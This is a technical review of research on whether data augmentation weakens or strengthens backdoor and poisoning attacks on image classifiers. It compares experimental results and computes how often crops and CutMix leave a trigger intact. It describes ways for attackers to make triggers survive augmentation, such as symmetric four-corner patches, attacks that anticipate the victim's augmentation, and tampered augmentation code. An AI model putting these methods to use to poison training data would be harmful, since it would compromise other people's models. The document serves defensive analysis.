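The second experiment in the 2020 paper covers a different threat, an attack called Witches' Brew, so its results shouldn't be read as results on backdoors. The attacker picks one test image in advance and tries to make the finished network misclassify it. To do this, the attacker changes 1% of the training images by at most 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The attack uses no trigger and leaves the chosen test image unaltered.

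Borgnia and colleagues tested a basic attacker, who doesn't know about the augmentation, and an adaptive one, who prepares the altered images on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and the baseline used crops and flips. One of the augmentations, MaxUp, makes several altered copies of each image (here, four with different Cutout squares) and trains on the copy that the network currently does worst on. DP-SGD, an older defence, adds random noise to the weight corrections to limit each image's influence.

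| Training method | Basic attack success (%) | Adaptive attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 90 | 92.1 |
| Mixup | 45 | 72 | 91.5 |
| Mixup with four images | 5 | 55 | 87.5 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.6 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81 | 91.6 |
| MaxUp with Cutout | 5 | 20 | 86.1 |
| DP-SGD, stronger noise | 1 | 40 | 81.6 |

Mixup halved the basic attack's success rate and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 72% of the time. MaxUp held the adaptive attack to 20% but lowered accuracy by 6 points. It still did better than DP-SGD, which lost more accuracy and stopped fewer attacks. In this experiment, the methods that gave strong protection also reduced accuracy, although the paper's title claims there is no trade-off.

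The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. Each run gives a single success or failure, so a rate of 60% over 20 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points. CutMix did better against the adaptive attacker than against the basic one, which could easily be chance. *DP-InstaHide* reports mixup's result against the adaptive attacker as 72.73%, which is 8 successes out of 11 and can't come from 20 runs, so some figures may rest on fewer runs than the paper states.

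CutMix worked better than mixup against the patch trigger but worse against the basic version of Witches' Brew. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a survey of a related family of poisoning attacks, cites work in which mixup and CutMix weakened backdoors, but it concludes that the effect of augmentation on poisoning attacks is unpredictable.

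Mixup lost much of its benefit once the attacker prepared for it, but neither the 2020 paper nor *DP-InstaHide* tested a backdoor attacker who expected CutMix. Such an attacker might choose a trigger that still works after part of the image is gone. The drop from 45.6% to 7.0% is therefore an estimate for an attacker who uses a standard patch and doesn't adapt.

### The guarantee in DP-InstaHide

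*DP-InstaHide* goes further than the experiments and offers a mathematical guarantee, based on differential privacy. A random procedure is differentially private if changing one item in its input hardly changes the probability of any output. In the version used here, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one image, and any set U of possible outputs of the procedure M,

Pr[ M(D) ∈ U ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ U ]

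A smaller ε means stronger privacy. It also limits poisoning, because if no single image can noticeably affect the data the network trains on, a single altered image can't noticeably affect the network.

The procedure averages k training images with equal weights and then adds random noise, drawn from a Laplace distribution of scale σ, to every pixel. Borgnia and colleagues prove that producing T such mixtures gives

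ε ≤ T ÷ (kσ)

Mixing more images improves this bound in proportion to k, so the victim can get the same bound with less noise. To connect privacy to poisoning, they use an earlier theorem by Ma, Zhu and Hsu. Let J be the attacker's expected cost, a number that is never negative and is high when the attack fails. If the attacker alters l images, then

J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−lε) · J(clean data)

This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of altered images grows. With ε = 0.1, the attacker's cost is guaranteed to stay at or above 90% of its original value if one image is altered, and 37% if ten are. For 500, the number in the milder patch experiment, the guaranteed minimum is practically zero, so the theorem guarantees no meaningful protection.

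To guarantee that 500 altered images could at most halve the loss the attacker is trying to minimize, ε would have to be below about 0.0014. Under the paper's exact formula for ε, a victim who makes 50,000 mixtures from 50,000 images would then have to add noise to every pixel with a scale about 720 times the largest total difference between any two images. No network could learn from such data. According to the paper, however, privacy methods usually protect better in practice than the theory guarantees, because the theory covers the worst case.

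The proof covers mixup with added noise but not CutMix, MaxUp or mixup alone, so it can't explain why CutMix worked against the patch. The experiments with added noise used a triggerless attack, and in them MaxUp with noise of scale 16/255 stopped the adaptive attack completely. When Borgnia and colleagues presented *DP-InstaHide* at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022, they no longer claimed in the abstract that augmentation nullifies attacks. They described the privacy guarantee as a strong foundation for building defences, which is closer to what they had proved.

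### AttentionMix as part of a larger defence

Later researchers designed augmentations specifically to break up triggers. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed AttentionMix, which tries to blend the part of an image that the network relies on most. It doesn't need a transformer, because it measures attention by squaring the values in a CNN's final feature maps and adding them up at each position. Where the total is high, it blends the image with the same region of a second image, and it leaves the rest unchanged. In a network that has started to learn a backdoor, the region with high totals is likely to contain the trigger.

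The new label depends on how important the blended region is to each image, not just on its area. In the paper's example, a cat's face blended with part of a dog picture is labeled 61% cat and 39% dog.

AttentionMix is only one part of the defence. Zhu and colleagues first train a network to learn the backdoor, and use it to flag images that it classifies with unusual confidence. They then train a second network on the remaining images with AttentionMix. Finally, they replace the labels of the flagged images and train the second network on those as well.

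The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before that final stage. The first four attacks use dirty labels and alter 10% of the whole training set. The Dynamic attack uses a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, filtering only (%) | ASR, filtering and AttentionMix (%) | Clean accuracy, filtering only (%) | Clean accuracy, filtering and AttentionMix (%) |
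|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| Blended | 99.8 | 76.7 | 1.4 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| WaNet | 95.8 | 91.0 | 25.2 | 92.9 | 91.6 |
| Dynamic | 95.2 | 93.0 | 50.0 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| Turner's clean-label attack | 96.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 93.6 | 93.1 |

The Blended result is the most useful because it extends the case to an image-wide trigger with dirty labels. Filtering left enough altered images in the training set for the attack to succeed on 76.7% of triggered images, and adding AttentionMix cut this to 1.4%. AttentionMix also considerably weakened WaNet and Dynamic but did not stop them. The complete defence reduced the success rate of all five attacks to about 1% or less.

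AttentionMix lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points compared with filtering alone, but the final stage more than made up for this under all five attacks. Zhu and colleagues never tested AttentionMix without filtering, so it may do much worse on a training set that still contains all the altered images. Ordinary augmentation wasn't enough in their experiments, since the undefended networks trained with crops and flips still had ASRs above 95%.

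They also tested the complete defence with mixup and CutMix in place of AttentionMix. Both kept the ASR of BadNets and Blended below 4%, but Dynamic reached 42% with mixup and 53% with CutMix, compared with 1.1% with AttentionMix. The paper prints almost identical figures for WaNet and Dynamic in three of the four rows of this comparison, which may be a copying error, so the WaNet figures for the other augmentations are best ignored. The defence remains a standard point of comparison, and *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* included it in its tests in 2026.

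### Generated training images

Generative augmentation uses an image generator to make new variants of the training images, which helps when a dataset is small. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing attacks work in this setting. They used six small datasets, with roughly 30 to 100 original images per class, and made four variants of each image with Stable Diffusion. The attacker altered 20% of the target class without changing any labels. The triggers went on the original images in runs without generated images, and on the generated images in the other runs. The table gives the average over the six datasets.

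| Attack | ASR, original images only (%) | ASR, with generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 25.3 | 18.4 |
| COMBAT | 22.7 | 7.9 |
| Refool | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| BadNets, with correct labels | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Sleeper Agent | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Turner's clean-label attack | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Average ASR fell for five of the six attacks. It fell most, by 14.84 points, for COMBAT, which trains a trigger generator against a stand-in classifier. But four of the attacks had average ASRs of about 6% or less even on the original images, so the main evidence comes from COMBAT and Narcissus. COMBAT's ASR fell from 40.9% to 14.9% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and from 44.8% to 17.3% on celebrity faces. Narcissus's fell from 32.4% to 11.2% on pet images but rose slightly on the faces, from 73.2% to 75.2%.

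These drops are more impressive because the attacker altered more images. Adding generated images expands a class of 100 originals to 500, so altering 20% of the class means altering about 100 images instead of 20.

Xiang and colleagues think the attacks weaken because generated images remain easier to recognise after the attacker alters them, so the network relies less on the trigger. They measured how confident a clean network was in the true class of triggered images. On the ImageNet subset, its average confidence was 0.33 for original images and 0.45 for generated ones, which fits this explanation. On the pet pictures it was almost the same for both, at 0.29 and 0.30, yet COMBAT's ASR still fell from 18.1% to 4.4%, so something else probably contributes.

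The protection also disappeared when Xiang and colleagues designed an attack for generated images, which puts the trigger into the generator's internal representation of an image instead of its pixels. Its ASR averaged 71.7% over the six datasets, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and reached 98.3% on the small CIFAR-10 set. This attacker tampers with the augmentation itself, which requires more access than adding images to the training set. The experiment also doesn't show whether clean generated images would dilute triggers in the originals, because the triggers in the augmented runs were always in the generated images.

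## The case that augmentation leaves backdoors intact or strengthens them

The best evidence that augmentation can strengthen a backdoor comes from Turner and colleagues. Random crops and flips made a trigger in one corner of the image almost useless, but raised the ASR when the same pattern appeared in all four corners. In other work, attacks still succeeded under augmentation but needed more poisoned data. However, most of the attacks that still worked under augmentation came from researchers who had expected it, and several assume that the attacker controls training. Results for simpler triggers are mixed.

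### One corner or four

Turner and colleagues first used a black-and-white 3×3 pattern in one corner of each altered image. Because crops and flips might obscure it during training, they also tried putting the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that flipping the image leaves the trigger unchanged. They compared the two triggers on CIFAR-10 with "frog" as the target class, using their clean-label attack and a ResNet trained from scratch. The augmentation was random left-right flips, random crops of 2 pixels and rescaling each image's pixel values.

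Without augmentation, the one-corner and four-corner triggers were about equally effective. Augmentation made the one-corner trigger "essentially ineffective" but made the four-corner trigger more effective.

The four-corner trigger survives because crops and flips always leave some of it visible, but this doesn't explain why its ASR rose. Turner and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the task harder. The network has to classify shifted and mirrored images as well as the originals, so it relies more on the trigger, which stays easy to recognise. They distorted the altered images based on the same reasoning. But they didn't test this explanation, and the comparison covers only one target class.

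A second experiment covered all ten classes, using augmentation and a fainter four-corner trigger that changed each affected pixel by only 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The attack worked with 300 or more altered images, which is 6% of the target class and 0.6% of the training set. Wherever the faint trigger had an ASR above 20%, switching to the full-strength trigger at test time raised the ASR to nearly 100%. There were no matching runs without augmentation, so this experiment shows that the backdoor can survive augmentation, but not whether augmentation helps it. Across the experiments, augmentation raised clean accuracy from 87% to 92%, so victims have a good reason to use it regardless of its effect on backdoors.

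The number of corners may also explain a conflict between two later results. With ordinary augmentation, Turner's attack succeeded in only 1% of the trials that Schwarzschild and colleagues ran, but it had an ASR of 96.9% on the undefended networks of Zhu and colleagues. Some later versions of the attack, including the one in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026), put the pattern in all four corners. If the first study used a one-corner trigger and the second a four-corner trigger, that would produce a gap like this, although the studies may also have differed in other important ways.

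### Attacks that need more poison under augmentation

*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021) has the most detailed measurements of how augmentation and poisoning rate interact. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, some broad and some fine, and the attack's trigger sets a few of these waves to fixed values. The change covers the whole image but is too faint for people to see. The attack uses dirty labels, and the poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set.

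In Hammoud and Ghanem's study, the attacker trains the network and uses augmentation deliberately. Compressing the triggered images almost completely disabled the backdoor in a network trained without augmentation. To prevent this, Hammoud and Ghanem trained networks on images processed with JPEG compression, an autoencoder (a network that reduces an image to a short code and rebuilds it), or both. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for ResNet34 on uncompressed CIFAR-10 test images.

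| Poisoning rate (%) | ASR, no such augmentation (%) | ASR, autoencoder (%) | ASR, JPEG (%) | ASR, both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 66.5 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 91.0 | 80.7 | 78.9 | 17.1 |
| 1.0 | 91.8 | 95.8 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| 3.0 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.6 | 94.7 |

Augmentation appears to be an excellent defence at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, but it makes almost no difference at 1%. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives the rate needed for an ASR of 50% as about 0.17% without augmentation, 0.32% with either method and 0.66% with both. On CIFAR-10, that is roughly 90, 160 and 330 altered images. These are rough estimates from a few widely spaced rates, but they suggest that one augmentation about doubled the poison needed and two almost quadrupled it. Clean accuracy stayed between 93.9% and 94.8% throughout.

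Augmentation can therefore change the poisoning rate an attack needs without stopping the attack. A study that tested only one rate could find that augmentation works very well or not at all, depending on the rate. This may explain some of the disagreement in the literature, as it does for comparisons of architectures. A defence that doubles the number of poisoned images needed is useful against an attacker who can alter only a few images, but does little against one who can easily alter more.

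The size of the shift depended on the network and the dataset. WideResNet34 learned the trigger from fewer poisoned images, so the effect appeared at a lower poisoning rate. At 0.1%, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 85% without augmentation, 64% with the autoencoder, 69% with JPEG and 2% with both. At 0.2%, its ASR was above 80% with or without augmentation. On traffic signs, augmentation made little difference to ResNet34 even at 0.2%, where the ASR was 84% without augmentation and 79% to 88% with it.

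The results for WideResNet34 on traffic signs at a poisoning rate of 1% don't fit the pattern. The ASR fell from 99.8% to 47.0% with the autoencoder and 43.8% with JPEG, but only to 88.5% with both. Clean accuracy also fell, from 96.9% to between 92% and 93%. Unstable training seems a more likely cause than augmentation simply making the trigger harder to learn, because then using both methods should have lowered the ASR at least as much as using one.

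JPEG augmentation also made the backdoor more robust to compression at test time. Without the augmentation, JPEG compression of 20% was enough to cut the ASR to almost zero, but with it the ASR stayed above 80% even beyond 25% compression, a level that lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. Training on compressed images may therefore weaken compression as a test-time defence. If the poisoning rate is high enough for the network to learn the trigger despite the augmentation, the network may also learn to recognise the trigger after compression.

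More recent work also suggests that an attacker can prepare for compression. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports that an attack adapted to compression reached an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 98.9% at 2%. Because both figures are near the maximum, they don't show how much additional poisoning, if any, the compression required.

### Ordinary dirty-label triggers

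Zhu and colleagues found that dirty-label attacks on undefended networks can survive standard augmentation with crops and flips without special preparation. Mixing augmentations can also fail against a simple clean-label patch, as mixup did when Borgnia and colleagues altered every image in the target class.

Random combinations of augmentations seem to weaken simple triggers more than others. *A Robust Attack* (2025) compared several attacks with and without them and plotted the ASR during training. With augmentation, BadNets, Blended and SIG stayed below 60% for long periods, while SSBA remained at around 80%. The paper's own displacement attack stayed close to 100%, although it was much less stable on CIFAR-10 than on handwritten digits. These results support both sides of the debate, since the same augmentations substantially weakened three standard attacks and barely affected one designed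 to withstand them. They don't show which augmentations weakened the attacks.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) tests mixup and Cutout separately, using each in further training meant to remove a backdoor from a network that already contains one. It covers BadNets and Trojan, an attack that computes its trigger from a trained network.

| Attack | Measure | Before (%) | After mixup (%) | After Cutout (%) |
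|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ASR | 100.0 | 68.2 | 28.2 |
| BadNets | Clean accuracy | 85.7 | 80.3 | 82.7 |
| Trojan | ASR | 100.0 | 96.2 | 50.2 |
| Trojan | Clean accuracy | 81.2 | 71.8 | 80.1 |

Mixup barely affected Trojan and lowered clean accuracy by almost 10 points. Cutout did better, but the ASR was still 28% for one attack and 50% for the other. The paper concludes that augmentation weakens a backdoor only when its changes resemble the trigger. The results fit this explanation, since the paper's version of Cutout removed a 3×3 square, the usual size of the BadNets patch. But two attacks and two augmentations are not enough to establish a general rule. Removing an existing backdoor may also be harder than preventing one, and further training could have lowered the ASR somewhat even without augmentation.

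### Transformations at test time

Some papers use "augmentation" to mean changes made to triggered images at test time, after the classifier has been trained. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) appear to do this in *INK* when they report the ASR of several attacks "under different image augmentations". They explain the results by whether each attack had already used similar changes during training, which makes sense only if the changes in the table were made at test time. The figures below are for CIFAR-10.

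| Test-time transformation | WaNet ASR (%) | LIRA ASR (%) | Sleeper Agent ASR (%) | Narcissus ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 95.2 | 78.6 | 99.0 |
| Random noise | 58.9 | 13.5 | 52.3 | 93.8 |
| Lens-like distortion | 62.4 | 98.7 | 46.9 | 94.3 |
| Random affine change (such as a shift or rotation) | 39.5 | 96.1 | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| Shrinking and padding | 51.9 | 96.1 | 45.2 | 94.5 |
| Median filter and shrinking | 39.9 | 98.4 | 37.5 | 95.2 |

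WaNet lost between about a third and three fifths of its ASR. Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack, also weakened under every transformation except the affine one. Narcissus stayed above 90% throughout. LIRA, in which the attacker trains the classifier and a trigger generator together, withstood all the geometric changes but fell to 13.5% with random noise. On traffic signs, by contrast, noise cut WaNet to 3% and left LIRA at 85%.

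These figures don't show whether a victim's augmentation would have prevented the backdoors. Their relevance lies in the proposed explanation that LIRA and Narcissus held up because the attacker had already used several augmentations in training. On this account, augmentation made the backdoors more robust, much as training on JPEG images did in Hammoud and Ghanem's study. LIRA's collapse under noise fits this account, since the INK paper gives noise as an example of a change absent from LIRA's training. The explanation suits Narcissus less well, because the paper says the attacker controls training in both attacks, while other studies treat Narcissus as a data-poisoning attack.

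INK's own trigger is the variance of an image's brightness, which is closely related to its contrast. Mirroring an image doesn't change this variance, and most other transformations change it only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the dirty-label version of INK kept an ASR of at least 96.8% under every transformation. On traffic signs, two transformations reduced its ASR to about 87%.

### When augmentation is the point of attack

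An attacker can also tamper with the augmentation itself. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, consider a victim who has a clean dataset but uses someone else's augmentation code. In their simplest attack, the code applies a particular transformation to some of the images and gives them the target label, so that the transformation becomes the trigger.

The six triggers tested were a vertical flip, a 45° rotation, colour inversion, blurring and two forms of CutMix. On CIFAR-10, each trigger led the network to give at least 98.7% of triggered images the attacker's label. (This measure appears to include images of the target class, because the figure for a network without a backdoor was 10%.) The vertical flip lowered clean accuracy by 2 points, and the others changed it by less than half a point. Training also included ordinary horizontal flips and small shifts, which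 did not stop the backdoors.

Rance and colleagues argue that augmentation would be a weaker defence against a tampered augmentation step than against BadNets, because a later transformation does not undo an earlier one. This is plausible for a rotation or a blur, but they did not test whether untampered mixup or CutMix, applied after the tampered step, would reduce the attack success rate.

A subtler version uses AugMix, an augmentation that blends several randomly altered copies of an image. The tampered code chooses the blending weights instead of drawing them at random, so that training on clean images changes the network in roughly the same way as training on poisoned images would. Unmodified AugMix could have produced every image and label. After ten epochs of clean training and ten tampered batches of 128 images, a ResNet50 assigned the attacker's label to 95.8% of triggered CIFAR-10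 images. Its clean accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 83.8% without the attack, so a careful victim might notice the loss. Most victims would notice a third attack, which used a tampered image generator and lowered clean accuracy on handwritten digits by at least 16 points.

Generated training images can give attackers a similar opportunity without such a large loss. Xiang and colleagues' attack on generative augmentation also worked when the victim's network differed from the one used to prepare the attack. The ASR was above 70% in most of these tests. The exception was a small ViT on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it was 50%.

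Other attackers use augmentation as a training tool. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, study datasets in which some classes have thousands of images and others only tens. Their attacker controls the training and augments clean images at whatever strength helps the network learn the rarer classes, but augments altered images only weakly. Pang and colleagues chose this design because they accept the earlier finding that strong augmentation damages backdoors.

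The supplement to the 2026 version varies the strength of the augmentation applied to altered images on an uneven version of CIFAR-10. The ASR was 95.5% without augmentation and 93.5%, 97.3%, 94.8% and 97.6% at strengths one to four. The paper presents this as evidence that weak augmentation helps the attack by about 2 points, but the figures show no clear trend, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The attack also adds its trigger after the augmentation, so the augmentation never distorts the trigger. The results are therefore poor evidence of how a victim's augmentation would affect the attack.

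### Can an attacker anticipate the augmentation?

A defender could reply that most of the surviving attacks succeeded because their designers knew what augmentation to expect. This fairly describes the four-corner trigger, the displacement attack and the JPEG-trained backdoor. If real attackers lack that knowledge, the results for unprepared attacks better indicate what augmentation would do in practice.

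It is quite realistic to assume that an attacker knows the victim will use crops and flips. Turner and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure, arguing that most people use the same standard methods. An attacker who expects crops and flips on CIFAR-10 will usually be right. To use the four-corner trigger, the attacker also doesn't need to know which images the victim will flip or how far each crop will move. Turner and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who prepared the altered images with a different architecture and dataset, and found the attack less powerful but still effective. That test did not cover an attacker who doesn't know which augmentation the victim uses.

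Attackers may also learn from published recipes which augmentations victims don't use. *Just Rotate it* (2022) studied triggers made by rotating objects, mainly as a way to fool object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. The researchers surveyed benchmark models and found none that used rotation as augmentation, and the ranges in use elsewhere went no further than 30° in either direction. They then trained detectors with rotations of up to 15°, 30° and 45°. This training had limited success against attacks that made the detector misname an object, and was insufficient against attacks that made it overlook one. So even a victim who guessed the general type of trigger would have had only partial protection.

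It is less certain that an attacker could anticipate stronger augmentation. The usual augmentation recipes for transformers are public, so an attacker could make a reasonable guess. But a victim can easily change the recipe, and preparing for one kind of change doesn't necessarily help with another, as LIRA's result with noise shows. Preparation can also work only partly, as it did for the attacker who prepared for mixup in Borgnia and colleagues' triggerless test.

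The four-corner experiment used only crops and flips, and the CutMix experiments by Borgnia and colleagues used a simple patch. Testing the four-corner trigger against CutMix, the strongest of these defences, at several poisoning rates would show whether an attacker can prepare for it as easily as for crops and flips.

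## How each augmentation changes the trigger and its label

Augmentation can weaken a backdoor by damaging the trigger, or by showing the network the trigger and the target class separately. Random crops damage a corner patch far more often than CutMix does, but CutMix defended better in experiments by Borgnia and colleagues, probably because it also produces many pieces of target-class images without the patch. It can't produce such pieces when the trigger covers the whole image, so its success against small patches may not carry over to image-wide triggers, though there is little direct evidence on this.

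The percentages below for crops, Cutout and CutMix are this report's own calculations from the rules of each method, not experimental results. They apply to 32×32 images such as those in CIFAR-10.

### Crops and flips

With 4 pixels of padding on each side, the 32×32 crop window has 9 possible positions across and 9 down, so there are 81 equally likely crops. If the trigger is a 3×3 square in the bottom right corner, 5 of the 9 positions in each direction keep all of it:

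(5 ÷ 9) × (5 ÷ 9) = 25 ÷ 81 ≈ 31%

The trigger disappears in 32 of the 81 crops (40%), and only part of it remains in another 24 (30%). When the whole trigger remains, it has usually moved by a few pixels, and a flip moves it to the other side of the image half the time.

With a trigger in all four corners, at least one copy is always whole, because a crop window that cuts into the copies on one side of the image doesn't cut into the opposite side. This is consistent with the experiment by Turner and colleagues, in which the four-corner trigger survived.

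Crops and flips don't change an image's label, but a crop can remove the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, this leaves an ordinary truck mislabelled "bird". In a clean-label attack, it leaves a correctly labelled bird, from which the network can learn to recognise birds without the trigger. Crops should therefore weaken clean-label attacks more than dirty-label ones.

The attack's success also depends on how many images the attacker alters. Zhu and colleagues found that BadNets still worked under crops and flips when the attacker altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a 3×3 corner trigger, about 1,500 of those images would show the whole trigger in each pass through the data. If the attacker altered 500 images, only about 150 would. By this crude measure, cropping roughly triples the number of altered images an attacker needs. The true factor could be smaller, because the network may still learn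 from a partial trigger.

### Triggers that move

A trigger that survives a crop has usually moved, so it matters whether a network can learn a trigger that keeps changing place. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) first studied triggers that never moved during training. They trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with a 3×3 black-and-grey square on a quarter of the training images and dirty labels. They added the square after cropping, so it was always in the same corner. Moving it by only 2 or 3 pixels at test time cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also sharply reduced the ASR, but brightening them had no effect.

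Li and colleagues then tried two transformations of the whole test image. One was a left-right flip. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image by a few pixels and adds a black border of random width on each side to restore its size, which moves the trigger and makes it slightly smaller. They also trained networks on images that they had randomly flipped and shrunk by up to 4 pixels after adding the trigger. The table gives the results for ResNet-34.

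| Attack | Trigger during training | ASR, unchanged test images (%) | ASR, flipped (%) | ASR, shrunk by 2 pixels (%) | ASR, shrunk by 4 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed | 100.0 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| BadNets | varied | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended | fixed | 100.0 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Blended | varied | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Turner's clean-label attack | fixed | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |
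| Turner's clean-label attack | varied | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

The transformations stopped almost every attack when the trigger had been fixed in training, and hardly affected any attack when it had varied. The exception was the flip, which did nothing against Turner's attack because its trigger is symmetrical. Shrinking by 4 pixels cost the ResNet-34 models about 3 points of clean accuracy. ("Blended" is misleading here, because Li and colleagues used a faint 3×3 square for this attack, not an image-wide overlay.)

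Li and colleagues present the varied training as a way for an attacker to strengthen a backdoor. But to train the networks they tested against the transformations, they applied the random changes to the clean images too, much as a victim would when using flips and small shifts as ordinary augmentation. The results therefore suggest that such augmentation doesn't prevent a dirty-label patch attack with many poisoned images, and that it makes the resulting backdoor harder to stop at test time. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (2022) similarly argues that its trigger keeps working on transformed images because the network was trained on cropped and rotated copies produced by augmentation.

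These dirty-label attacks altered 20–25% of the training set, so the experiment provides little evidence about attackers who alter fewer images. Turner's attack altered a quarter of the target class, or 2.5% of the set, and did weaken when the trigger varied, with its ASR on unchanged test images falling from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19. Li and colleagues think a more varied trigger needs more altered images, which agrees with the crop calculation. The added robustness was also limited, as the ASR fell sharply once they shrank test images by more than the 4 pixels used in training.

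Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, also transformed triggered test images, using VGG-16 networks and three attacks. They tried flips, crops, rotation, blur, noise, colour changes and Cutout, among others, and no single transformation stopped all three attacks. Cropping to half the image and flipping it vertically worked best. They then used this combination to change labels in self-training, where a network labels images itself and then trains on those labels. A backdoored network normally gives triggered images the target label again, and in most of their pilot tests the ASR stayed at about 100%. Transforming labelled images before the network relabels them makes the target label less likely, and Pal and colleagues report that this helped considerably.

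### Mixup fades the trigger and the label together

When mixup gives an altered image a weight of λ, the trigger appears at strength λ and the target class gets at least λ of the label. For example, if a bird with a white square has a weight of 70% and a clean truck 30%, the square is 70% as strong as before and the label is 70% bird. The network can learn to assign a higher probability to bird when the square is stronger. The attacker then uses the square at full strength, which is stronger than almost anything the network saw in training. This shouldn't harm the attack, since Li and colleagues found no loss from brightening a trigger at test time.

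This would explain why mixup did nothing when Borgnia and colleagues altered every image in the target class. They say the network can still associate the class with the patch. But this doesn't explain why mixup halved the ASR when they altered only a tenth of the class. They suggest that mixup smooths the boundaries between classes and removes small "gerrymandered" regions, where a few poisoned images have a different label from the images around them. Such regions might matter more when only a few images carry the patch, but they didn't test this.

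Mixup could also make a faint trigger too faint to learn. A Blended overlay with α = 0.2 drops to a strength of 0.1 in an equal mixture. Whether that is enough probably depends on the network, since the faintest overlay that Yuan and colleagues tested worked on ResNets but mostly failed on DeiTs.

### How often CutMix damages a patch

*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) chooses λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and makes each side of the pasted box √(1 − λ) times the corresponding side of the image. It centres the box at a random point, cuts off whatever falls outside the image, and adjusts the label to match the box's remaining area.

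Let s be the length of the box's side as a fraction of the image's, and a the same fraction for the patch, so that a = 1/8 for a 4×4 patch. Because λ is uniform, s has probability density 2s. In each direction, the box reaches a corner patch with probability a + s/2. The chance that it touches the patch is therefore

∫₀¹ 2s·(a + s/2)² ds = a² + 2a/3 + 1/8 ≈ 22%

For boxes at least twice as wide as the patch, the chance of covering it completely in one direction is s/2, which gives a total of about

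∫₀¹ 2s·(s/2)² ds = 1/8 ≈ 12%

The exact figure, calculated by treating smaller boxes separately, is 12.48%. The table compares CutMix with a padded crop and with Cutout, assuming that a 16×16 Cutout square can also extend beyond the image. The figures do not account for the rounding of boxes to whole pixels.

| Augmentation | Position of 4×4 patch | Patch whole (%) | Patch partly visible (%) | Patch gone (%) |
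|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop with 4-pixel padding | corner | 31 | 48 | 21 |
| Crop with 4-pixel padding | centre | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cutout | corner | 86 | 8 | 6 |
| Cutout | centre | 61 | 25 | 14 |
| CutMix | corner | 78 | 10 | 12 |
| CutMix | centre | 35 | 30 | 35 |

In their 2020 paper, Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix works because it may cut patches apart. It does cut some apart, but it is doubtful that this is the main reason. When they altered all 5,000 images of the target class, CutMix would have left at least 1,750 patches whole in each pass, even if the patch was in the centre of the image, and about 3,900 if it was in a corner. Yet the ASR was only 14%. Without CutMix, altering 500 images gave an ASR of 46%. If they used crops in both cases, these would have reduced both counts by the same proportion. Training with CutMix therefore included several times as many whole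 patches, but the network relied on them much less.

### Pieces of the target class without the patch

CutMix cuts a box from a donor image and pastes it over part of a base image. Each image is sometimes the donor and sometimes the base. When the donor is a bird with a corner patch, the box misses the patch 78% of the time, so the pasted piece shows part of the bird without the patch. Such a piece fills about 30% of the mixed image on average, making the label about 30% bird, and the network has to recognise the bird itself to predict that label.

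Borgnia and colleagues (2021) say that CutMix often produces mixtures without the patch, so the network doesn't rely on the patch alone. This explanation fits the recovery in clean accuracy when they altered every image in the class. Mixup can't have this effect, because every mixture that contains an altered bird also contains its patch.

The explanation is less convincing when the attacker alters only a tenth of the class. The other 4,500 birds have no patch, so the network can learn to recognise birds without it, yet CutMix still lowered the ASR from 46% to 7%. Part of the reason may be that CutMix divides the label between the two mixed images according to the area each covers. A 4×4 patch covers only 1.6% of a CIFAR-10 image, and a network trained on area-based labels may learn to give such a small region little influence on its answer.

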